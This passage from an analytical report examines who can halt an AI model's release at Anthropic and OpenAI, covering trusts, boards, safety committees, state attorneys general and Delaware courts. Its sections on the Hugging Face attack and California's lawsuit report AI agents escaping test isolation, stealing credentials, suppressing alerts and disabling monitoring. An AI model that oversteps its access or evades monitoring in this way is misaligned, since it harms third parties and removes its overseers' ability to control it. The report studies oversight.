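| 4 to 3, after the trust fills its vacant seat | Fails | Passes |
| 3 to 3 again, because one of the trust's four directors is absent | Passes | Fails |

If the tie-break still applies, as assumed in the last row, the chief executive decides either motion, so the default outcome no longer matters. The exception for conflicts of interest would probably stop him from using the tie-break to save his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway.

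The trust could have ended such a tie by electing a fourth director who agreed with the other three. No other shareholder had a vote on that seat. But the trust would have needed a suitable candidate and enough trustees in favour. By then, the model might already have been on sale if the company's rules allowed a release in the meantime. Leaving a seat vacant for five months therefore weakens the trust, even if nobody is in dispute at the time.

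An earlier version of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred shareholders' director to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. A full set of four trust directors would have made up only 57% of a seven-member board, so they would have needed one more vote. Anthropic has since removed that provision.

loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed, and it is unclear whether the chief executive's tie-break survived. The Legal 500's account of what happens when the founders can't agree concerns the Class F share, and has no bearing on a tie among directors. The third of the seats that the trust does not fill has probably changed hands in effect, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists. Founder LLC's 50.1% now decides who sits in every seat outside the trust's majority, so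 a future board could consist entirely of directors chosen by the trustees and directors chosen by the founders.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both came from the trust. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally reserves those seats for independent directors, but Anthropic can put her there because the trust's voting power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

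### A dispute over releasing a model

Most decisions about a model fall under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and would never reach the board. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the safety officer could release a model without the trust's permission, although Anthropic consulted the trust on changes to the policy.

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its safety officer in October 2024. If he still holds that job and the division of responsibility is unchanged, two members of Founder LLC make the final decision. Kaplan might well oppose a release, and his objection would carry weight because he is the chief science officer and has a vote on the Class F share. But he isn't independent of the company the way a trustee is.

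Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what an objector could demand. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's risks. Under version 3, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month. The new version also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article.

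Kaplan's team might find the safeguards on a new model too weak while a rival is about to release something similar. Under the old policy, the team could have told Dario Amodei that a release would break a published promise. The trust's directors could have made the same argument to the board without settling how large the risk was. Under version 3, Amodei can answer that Anthropic has no significant lead and that the promise does not apply. The executives, who have the most to lose from a delay, make that judgement themselves, at least at first.

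The board could still forbid the release, since directors can give a chief executive orders without a safety policy. The trust's directors would have to learn of the problem in time and persuade their colleagues that the danger justified the cost. They would need four votes out of seven, or a majority of whoever was present. If some of them sided with Amodei, the trust could remove them and elect others. Replacing directors mid-dispute would be slow and very public, and trustees who had spent years choosing them might reasonably hesitate.

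Kaplan defended the change, telling TIME magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy adds that a company that pauses alone leaves the lead to developers with weaker protections. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, a research group on AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and argued that an honest constraint was better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warned that many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

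The argument about competitors has force, but it is about whether a pause would reduce the danger to the world, not who should judge that a pause would be pointless. Anthropic could have kept the new exception but required the trust's agreement before using it. A dispute between the safety team and the chief executive would then have gone to someone with no shares.

Anthropic does sometimes hold models back. When Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among reasons to doubt the company, Amodei replied with his own list, which included the delayed release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. These decisions are evidence of what Amodei is willing to do when he is convinced of a danger, but a deadlock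 would begin over a danger he did not believe in.

Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models. An overseer who won a delay under that framework alone might stop customers from using a model while Anthropic's researchers kept using it to build the next one.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds stronger than the written policy. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that he and his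 colleagues would decide how much confidence was necessary, but then the trust could not enforce the pledge.

### Protection from investors, or control by the founders?

One argument for Anthropic's design is that it limits investors' power. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, and Gadinis argues that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can consider other interests. Its share classes add a more practical defence, because a hostile buyer could acquire every Class A share and still lose a general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%.

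This protection also covers pressure short of a takeover. A fund that wanted faster releases could not elect a director on its own, and Anthropic's prospectus warns Class A buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a vote. Fried and Reiter explain why investors might have preferred to keep a way out. The listing seems to have made that way out much harder to use without the founders' help, although the unpublished terms could show otherwise.

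Critics accept most of this but object to who benefits. The NDTV opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that the seven founders do little to check one another. They have worked together for years and share a belief in Anthropic's special role, and former employees told the writer that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, so each has a strong financial reason to keep the company growing. The Class F share protects them from other investors but does not reduce their own interest in the share price.

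The founders' unity could also be an advantage, because people who trust one another may find it easier to accept an expensive delay. The group left OpenAI together in 2020 and has not lost a member since. But outsiders cannot tell in advance whether the founders would restrain Amodei or support him. Four of them could refuse to back him in a shareholder vote, but a decision to release a model would not normally go to shareholders.

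In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita is a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than shareholders. These subjects correspond to the two parts of Anthropic's design, the founders' votes and the trustees. The founders' votes can make a commitment last only if the founders still want to keep it. The trustees have no shares and can hold to it when the founders waver, but they need directors who will vote with them and employees who will carry out the decision.

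Under the published rules, the trust should win a direct contest for control of the board if it has filled its seats and no override applies. The founders have the advantage in almost everything else. They run the company and probably make the first decision on each model, and the trust's directors would need four votes to overrule them. The trust has never publicly forced Anthropic to hold back a model, so nobody knows whether the staff would obey the trust's directors over the founders.

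The balance of power will shift as the founders leave. Once most have gone, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. An outside investor would then need more than one annual meeting to replace all the publicly elected directors, and the trust would keep its majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so he doubts that its trustees have the expertise to overrule the company's scientists about a dangerous model.

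## What can OpenAI's foundation, safety committee and state attorneys general make it do?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written promises that both powers would continue. OpenAI's overseers formally have more power than Anthropic's trustees, who elect only a majority of that company's directors. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

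### The structure since October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove its nonprofit from control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

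OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, now owns the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the corporation, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and employees and other investors hold the rest.

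The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint directors and are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but cannot appoint a director. The Foundation can also remove directors. Both attorneys general call its power to appoint "sole" but not its power to remove, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

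The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or issues more Class N shares. It generally needs the Foundation's approval to create any other shares that elect directors. Without that requirement, the company could create a new class of shares to outvote the Foundation's.

The Foundation's board alone could decide to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the listing.

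### What OpenAI promised the two states

The fullest public version of the promises is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for Bonta's agreement not to object to the restructuring. These are the promises that matter most in a dispute:

| Subject | OpenAI's promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Only the Foundation appoints them; it can also remove them | Lasts while the Foundation holds Class N shares |
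| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | No public definition of "safety and security" |
| Committee approval | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters | Contract unpublished |
| Releases | The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | No mention of training or internal use |
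| Staff and technology | The company supplies what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Contract unpublished |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and one other Foundation director stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Notice, not a veto |
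| Reporting | A public report every year and regular meetings with Bonta's office | No specific duty to report a halt |

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted in advance, and OpenAI cannot end it without his consent. But the memorandum specifies no penalty for a breach. Its parties are Bonta and the Foundation, and the company that trains the models is not a separate party. If the company ignored the committee, Bonta's clearest claim under the memorandum would be against the Foundation, for failing to use its powers.

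The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to prepare such a case. The 21 days do not start until his office has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also notify him before any material change to the committee's authority, although the memorandum does not specify how many days ahead.

Jennings obtained largely the same commitments as a condition of her Statement of No Objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. Under Delaware law she also represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

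The rule on safety decisions may be the most useful of these promises in a boardroom argument. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh safety against revenue, but OpenAI's directors must leave revenue out of safety decisions. They can still argue that a release serves the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits everyone. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, have written that the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who shares that view could sincerely vote for a release that the committee considers reckless.

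Only the paragraph on staff and technology specifies who prevails if the Foundation and the company cannot agree. The Foundation's board decides what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the company must provide it. No paragraph settles disagreements about safety as clearly, perhaps because the rule for them is in the unpublished contract on the committee's approval right.

### Who sits on the committee, and who sits on both boards

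Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He has no seat or vote on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His expertise should make it harder for executives to dismiss the committee's technical objections.

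The appointment came shortly before OpenAI's late October deadline to have a second director, besides Kolter, serving only on the Foundation's board. The California text refers to a "current" director, which could have meant moving an existing director off the company's board. A newcomer who has never voted on the company's affairs probably serves the requirement's purpose better.

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, according to an OpenAI list quoted in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. If nobody has left since, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the company's entire board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

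This overlap makes a standoff between the two boards unlikely, since the same nine people would have to vote differently on each. It also means that when the Foundation reviews a decision by the company's board, most of the reviewers took part in that decision. The mission-only rule reduces the legal conflict, because these directors owe the same safety duty on both boards, but they would still be reviewing their own work.

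The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. Still, part-time directors need staff to check test results, and the Foundation could use its right to resources to demand them.

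Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the trial partly answers this criticism. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that he had met no pushback. But the company accepted these requests, and the public does not know which models they concerned or how long the delays lasted.

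### If the committee orders a halt and Altman refuses

Suppose the committee decides that a new model's safeguards are too weak and orders OpenAI not to release it. Altman disagrees and tells the engineers to go ahead.

The two sides might first argue about whether the order was valid. The committee's voting rules are in a resolution of September 2024 or in some other document that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum also describes the committee's power as both a right to approve releases and a right to halt them, so it is unclear what would happen if the vote were tied. An approval rule would help even a unanimous committee, because the company could not release a model before the committee finished its review.

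OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, would give employees little help in deciding whose order to follow. It dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and gives the final decision to the company's leadership, subject to reversal by the board. It does not mention the committee's power to demand further safeguards, so an employee who consulted it could reasonably side with Altman.

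If Altman persisted, the committee could not dismiss him. The memorandum does not mention appointing or removing the chief executive, which the company's board normally does. Kolter and Christiano could make their case at the board's meeting, and the directors would have to judge it by the mission alone. The directors could order Altman to comply, or replace him.

If the company's board backs Altman, the dispute could go to the Foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors. Assuming that all eleven Foundation directors vote, that a simple majority decides, and that Kolter and Christiano support the halt, the outcome depends on the nine directors who sit on both boards. If at least five of them support the halt, the company's board can enforce it itself. If four do, the company's board refuses by five votes to four, but the Foundation's board supports the committee by six to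 five. If three or fewer do, both boards refuse. The Foundation's power to replace directors would therefore change the result only if exactly four of the nine sided with the committee. Altman is one of the nine, and the vote counts would change if he had to abstain.

A six-to-five majority of the Foundation's board could remove the company directors who had supported Altman and appoint others, who could then dismiss him. Altman would meanwhile be trying to win a sixth vote for his side. If the board sided with him, it could probably withdraw the safety committee's order or replace the committee's members, since the committee is part of the board. The memorandum requires the board to give Bonta advance notice of a material change in the committee's authority, but not of a change in its membership.

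The Foundation could also sue the company for breaching the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The case would be strong if the contract is as clear as the memorandum suggests, and a judge could order the company to take the model down. But the committee is not a separate legal body, so the Foundation's board would normally decide whether to sue. If that board had sided with Altman, the committee would need help from one of the attorneys general.

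Bonta could sue the Foundation for breaking its promises to him, and Jennings could act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, but they would first need to know about the dispute. The company's senior staff have to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI has promised timely information about its operations, but it has no specific duty to report that the committee ordered a halt or the chief executive refused to comply. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to delay a release while a dispute is pending, so customers might have been using the model for weeks before a judge heard the case.

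### The Hugging Face attack

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the most serious accident OpenAI has disclosed happened during internal testing. In May 2026 AI agents in the company's training and testing systems gained unauthorised access to the internet and began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic that month but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

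OpenAI had other opportunities to intervene. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, copying private code and stealing credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, ten weeks after the first known messages among the agents.

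The right to halt a release would not have helped here, because the agents did the damage before any release. The committee might have relied on its broader duty to oversee how OpenAI develops models, or on its approval right if the contract covers the conditions of a test. The memorandum lets it require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release" of a model. A company lawyer could argue that halting a release is therefore the most the committee can demand. The committee's lawyer could answer that stopping a dangerous test is a milder measure than holding back a product, and so falls within that limit.

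Both arguments assume that the committee knew what was happening. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether the committee played any part in the decisions of June and July. Its role after the attack is clear, because OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

### The pauses and the shelved model

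OpenAI halted some of its work in the following months. On 18 August it announced it would adopt new safeguards and slow its training in the meantime. It cited the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

In late September OpenAI said it would again pause training of its most capable models, after further incidents involving its agents. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

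Accounts generally attribute these decisions to "OpenAI" or "the company", which could mean Altman, the company's board or the committee. Not For Private Gain, for example, credits the company with the August pause but also complains that little is known about how the committee has used its powers. These accounts don't show whether the committee ordered any of the stops, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

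If Altman and his colleagues decided to pause training, the pauses, like Anthropic's delay of Mythos, are evidence only of how executives respond to dangers they see themselves. If the safety committee ordered the pauses, it has more power than the memorandum states, and OpenAI would strengthen its case by publishing the orders.

The August pause also exposed a weakness in the Preparedness Framework, which specifies no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but it classed Astra as critical in hacking without having done so. The committee therefore had no agreed standard to hold the company to. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards for Astra, which included isolated test environments and extra monitoring, as improvised.

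In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and with European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this policy, but the policy mostly covers models released to outsiders and omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. That commitment is OpenAI's most relevant promise about training, and California may not be able to enforce it under SB 53.

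### California's investigation and lawsuit

At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a compulsory demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into other security incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response.

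On 16 November Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His second claim is that the testing created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe tests have too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online.

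Much of the factual dispute is about what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that the tests were strictly controlled. He also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if that complaint is fair, it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

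According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state counters that an agent broke into an Australian government site for health statistics in June.

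Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company decides what to present in a briefing, while a subpoena is meant to let the investigator decide. A judge who compares Bonta's requests with OpenAI's answers will be much better placed to say whether the company complied.

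Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks the return of money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who received a misleading statement.

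Court-ordered changes would matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. He also expected the pretrial exchange of evidence to produce a fuller account of the attack, though Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent this. The state will presumably argue that OpenAI's voluntary fixes are not enough. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, some of them independent.

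### Bonta as supervisor of charities

Bonta could have brought the same two claims against an AI developer with no nonprofit. His power over OpenAI's structure comes from a separate role, supervising charities that operate or hold assets in California. In that role he can ask whether the Foundation's directors are pursuing its mission and protecting its assets, and he negotiated the memorandum in the same role. Neither claim in the lawsuit is for breach of the memorandum. He reserved his rights in other cases when he signed it, so it did not prevent him from suing.

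As a plaintiff under business law, Bonta can ask a judge to give orders directly to the company, but he has to prove deception, another unfair or unlawful practice, or a public nuisance. As supervisor of charities, he could act on a broken promise before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. For example, if Altman ignored an order from the committee, Bonta could ask the court to make the Foundation enforce it, without proving that the model was dangerous.

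Some campaigners want him to use this second role more. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition has asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum provide independent oversight. Such an inquiry could cover the shared directors and the committee's apparent lack of staff, which neither claim in the lawsuit covers.

Suing the Foundation also creates a conflict between the two roles. Any money the court takes from the Foundation comes out of the charitable assets that Bonta supervises, and a judgment against the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake. He therefore has a reason to prefer changes in OpenAI's conduct to a large payment. OpenAI has reasons to negotiate as well. It evidently values its agreements with both attorneys general, since it wrote to them in April 2026 that Musk's lawsuit could undermine those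 agreements, NDTV Profit reported. A settlement could extend the committee's power to training runs and require OpenAI to tell the state whenever an executive refuses one of the committee's orders.

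## What can a court do when directors, owners or overseers are at odds?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so a dispute about who controls either company would normally go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge who specialises in business law decides without a jury. Four of the state's company statutes could matter in a deadlock, but they are mainly for shareholders and directors. An evaluator or a member of the public who owns no shares cannot use any of them, even if she thinks a model is dangerous. The statutes do not apply to SpaceX, which owns xAI, because it moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

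### Deciding who holds office

Section 225, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, covers disputes over who is in charge. Any shareholder or director can sue, and so can an officer whose job is in question. The claimant must show that an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid or invalid. The judge can then declare who holds the post, or order a new election if there was no valid one. A director or officer who disobeys can be held in contempt of court, but the company faces a penalty of at most $5,000.

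Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both hold shares, so either could bring such a case. For example, if Anthropic's founders claimed to have overridden the trust by a supermajority vote, the trust could ask a judge to read the unpublished agreements and decide whether its directors still held their seats.

These cases can reach trial in 90 days or less, according to McNally's *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* (2017). They are fast because the question is narrow. Fox Rothschild's *Disputes over board composition or officer position* explains that judges leave out related complaints, such as breaches of fiduciary duty, unless they need to settle them to determine who is in office. A judge would therefore decide whether the trust had followed the rules when it removed a director, not whether the director had been right about a model.

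Such a ruling would have done little to help OpenAI's directors in November 2023, because it would not have required the staff to keep working for them.

The court can also remove a director, but only if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or an earlier judgment found them disloyal to the company. Even then, the judge must find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. An honest but reckless vote to release a model would not be grounds for removal.

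### Getting hold of the records

Section 220 lets a director examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it must prove the purpose is improper. Three directors who distrusted the chief executive's summary of a safety test could therefore demand the results.

Shareholders have a weaker right to inspect company records. A shareholder must make a demand under oath, give a proper purpose and describe the records fairly precisely. She can sue if the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, but the judge can usually order it to hand over only formal documents, such as its charter, the board's minutes and the papers that directors received before acting. To get an alarming test result that never reached the board, she would have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record was essential.

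The difference matters at OpenAI because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of the safety committee are directors of the Foundation but not of the company, so they cannot use a director's right to inspect the company's records. If the company withheld a test result from them, they would have to rely on its promises to the Foundation and the two states, or persuade the Foundation to demand the records as a shareholder.

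### How a court ended the deadlock at TransPerfect

Section 226 lets any shareholder ask the court to appoint a custodian, a person who acts for a company whose shareholders or directors are deadlocked. One ground is that the shareholders are too divided to elect new directors. Another is that the directors are too divided to act, the shareholders can't end the division, and the business is suffering or threatened with irreparable injury. The deadlock must generally have lasted for a significant time and be impossible to resolve by milder means, according to Richards Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022).

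The best-known modern example is TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 full-time employees. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded it in 1992 and were its joint chief executives and only directors. Elting owned 50 of the 100 shares and Shawe owned 49. The last share was in Shawe's mother's name, but he treated it as his own.

The founders, Shawe and Elting, had once been engaged, and their working relationship became hostile. In the Delaware Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Shawe v. Elting*, Seitz (2017) recounts that Shawe intercepted Elting's mail and read her emails to her lawyers. Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. Each held up the other's plans for acquisitions, hiring and pay. The company stayed profitable, but staff were leaving and major clients had begun to worry.

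Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014. After a six-day trial, Chancellor Andre Bouchard appointed one only to mediate. When the talks failed, he considered three options. Leaving the founders alone would let the damage continue. Giving the custodian a casting vote could require the court to supervise the company for decades, because the founders were young enough to go on quarrelling that long. In August 2015 he chose the third option, ordering the custodian to sell the company and to serve as a third director until the sale.

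Shawe appealed, arguing that the court had no power to order the sale of a solvent company. The Supreme Court upheld the order in February 2017, with one justice dissenting. The majority held that he had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong in any case, because the statute requires a custodian to continue the business "except when the Court shall otherwise order".

The custodian approached about 97 possible buyers and chose Shawe, who had offered more than the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor and would keep nearly all the staff. Elting had asked for the sale but objected to its result. Bouchard (2018), in *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, approved the deal, and the Supreme Court affirmed his judgment that May. TransPerfect puts the sale price at $770 million.

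### Why a custodian suits a tied board better than a safety dispute

TransPerfect's founders disagreed about almost everything, so separating them solved the problem regardless of who was right about any particular acquisition. Two groups of directors who disagree about one model might work well together on everything else, so selling the company would be out of all proportion to the dispute, and the buyer would still have to decide whether to release the model. The weights and the staff might also go to the highest bidder, who could be less cautious than either group. The custodian at TransPerfect could consider more than price, but his job was to preserve the business and get the best value for its owners.

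Bouchard's objection to a permanent casting vote is even stronger for an AI company. A developer makes important safety decisions every few months, so a custodian who settled each tie would become a private safety regulator, answerable to a judge with no training in AI safety.

The statute is also poorly suited to disputes over safety, because the claimant must show irreparable injury to "the business of the corporation". A delayed release could plainly cause such injury, but a director who fears that the model will help someone build a biological weapon would have to argue that the attack would ruin the company's reputation.

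Few AI companies are likely to meet the other conditions. At Anthropic, the trust could break a tie by filling its vacant seat, so the shareholders would not be powerless. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the dissenting directors. A standoff between two bodies, such as OpenAI's board and its safety committee, may not qualify either, because each could be unanimous. Judges do enforce these limits, as Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* shows in its account of a 2022 case. The court turned down a shareholder's request because the conditions for director deadlock were not met.

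### Why judges leave most decisions to directors

A shareholder who sued over the release itself would have to overcome the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that a decision was legitimate if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the result. Judges defer partly because they know less about a business than its directors do, and because they review risky decisions only after those decisions have gone wrong. If directors had to pay for every honest mistake, they would also refuse risks that shareholders want them to take.

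Public benefit corporations have their own version of the rule in Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which protects a director's attempt to balance profit, public purpose and the interests of the people affected if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If two directors studied an evaluator's warning, and one voted for release because a rival was already selling a similar model while the other voted to wait, both would almost certainly pass this test. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

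Section 367 limits who can sue over that balance. The claimants must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. OpenAI is unlisted, so a suit would need the full 2%, which was worth about $10 billion at the valuation implied by the Foundation's stake in October 2025. The Foundation and Microsoft both own far more than that. Anthropic's trust has only its single Class T share, so it would need an investor to join the suit. The section does not list remedies, but a judge could presumably declare a breach or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

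People whom a dangerous model might harm have no claim under these provisions, because directors do not owe them the duty to balance interests. They could still sue under other laws if injured.

Directors are more exposed to liability if they never looked for the danger. They are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The Court of Chancery described this test in *Caremark* (1996), and Delaware's Supreme Court adopted it ten years later. Most of these claims fail because bad faith is hard to prove. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court let a shareholder proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food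 safety, although safe food was essential to the business.

By analogy, the board of an AI company would take a legal risk if it had no regular way of hearing about dangerous test results. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, which makes the first kind of claim difficult. To win the second kind, a shareholder would have to prove what the directors themselves knew. What OpenAI's engineers saw before the Hugging Face attack would count only if someone had told the board. Even a successful claim usually ends with a payment to the company, long after the model's release.

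### Enforcing a charity's purpose: Musk v. OpenAI

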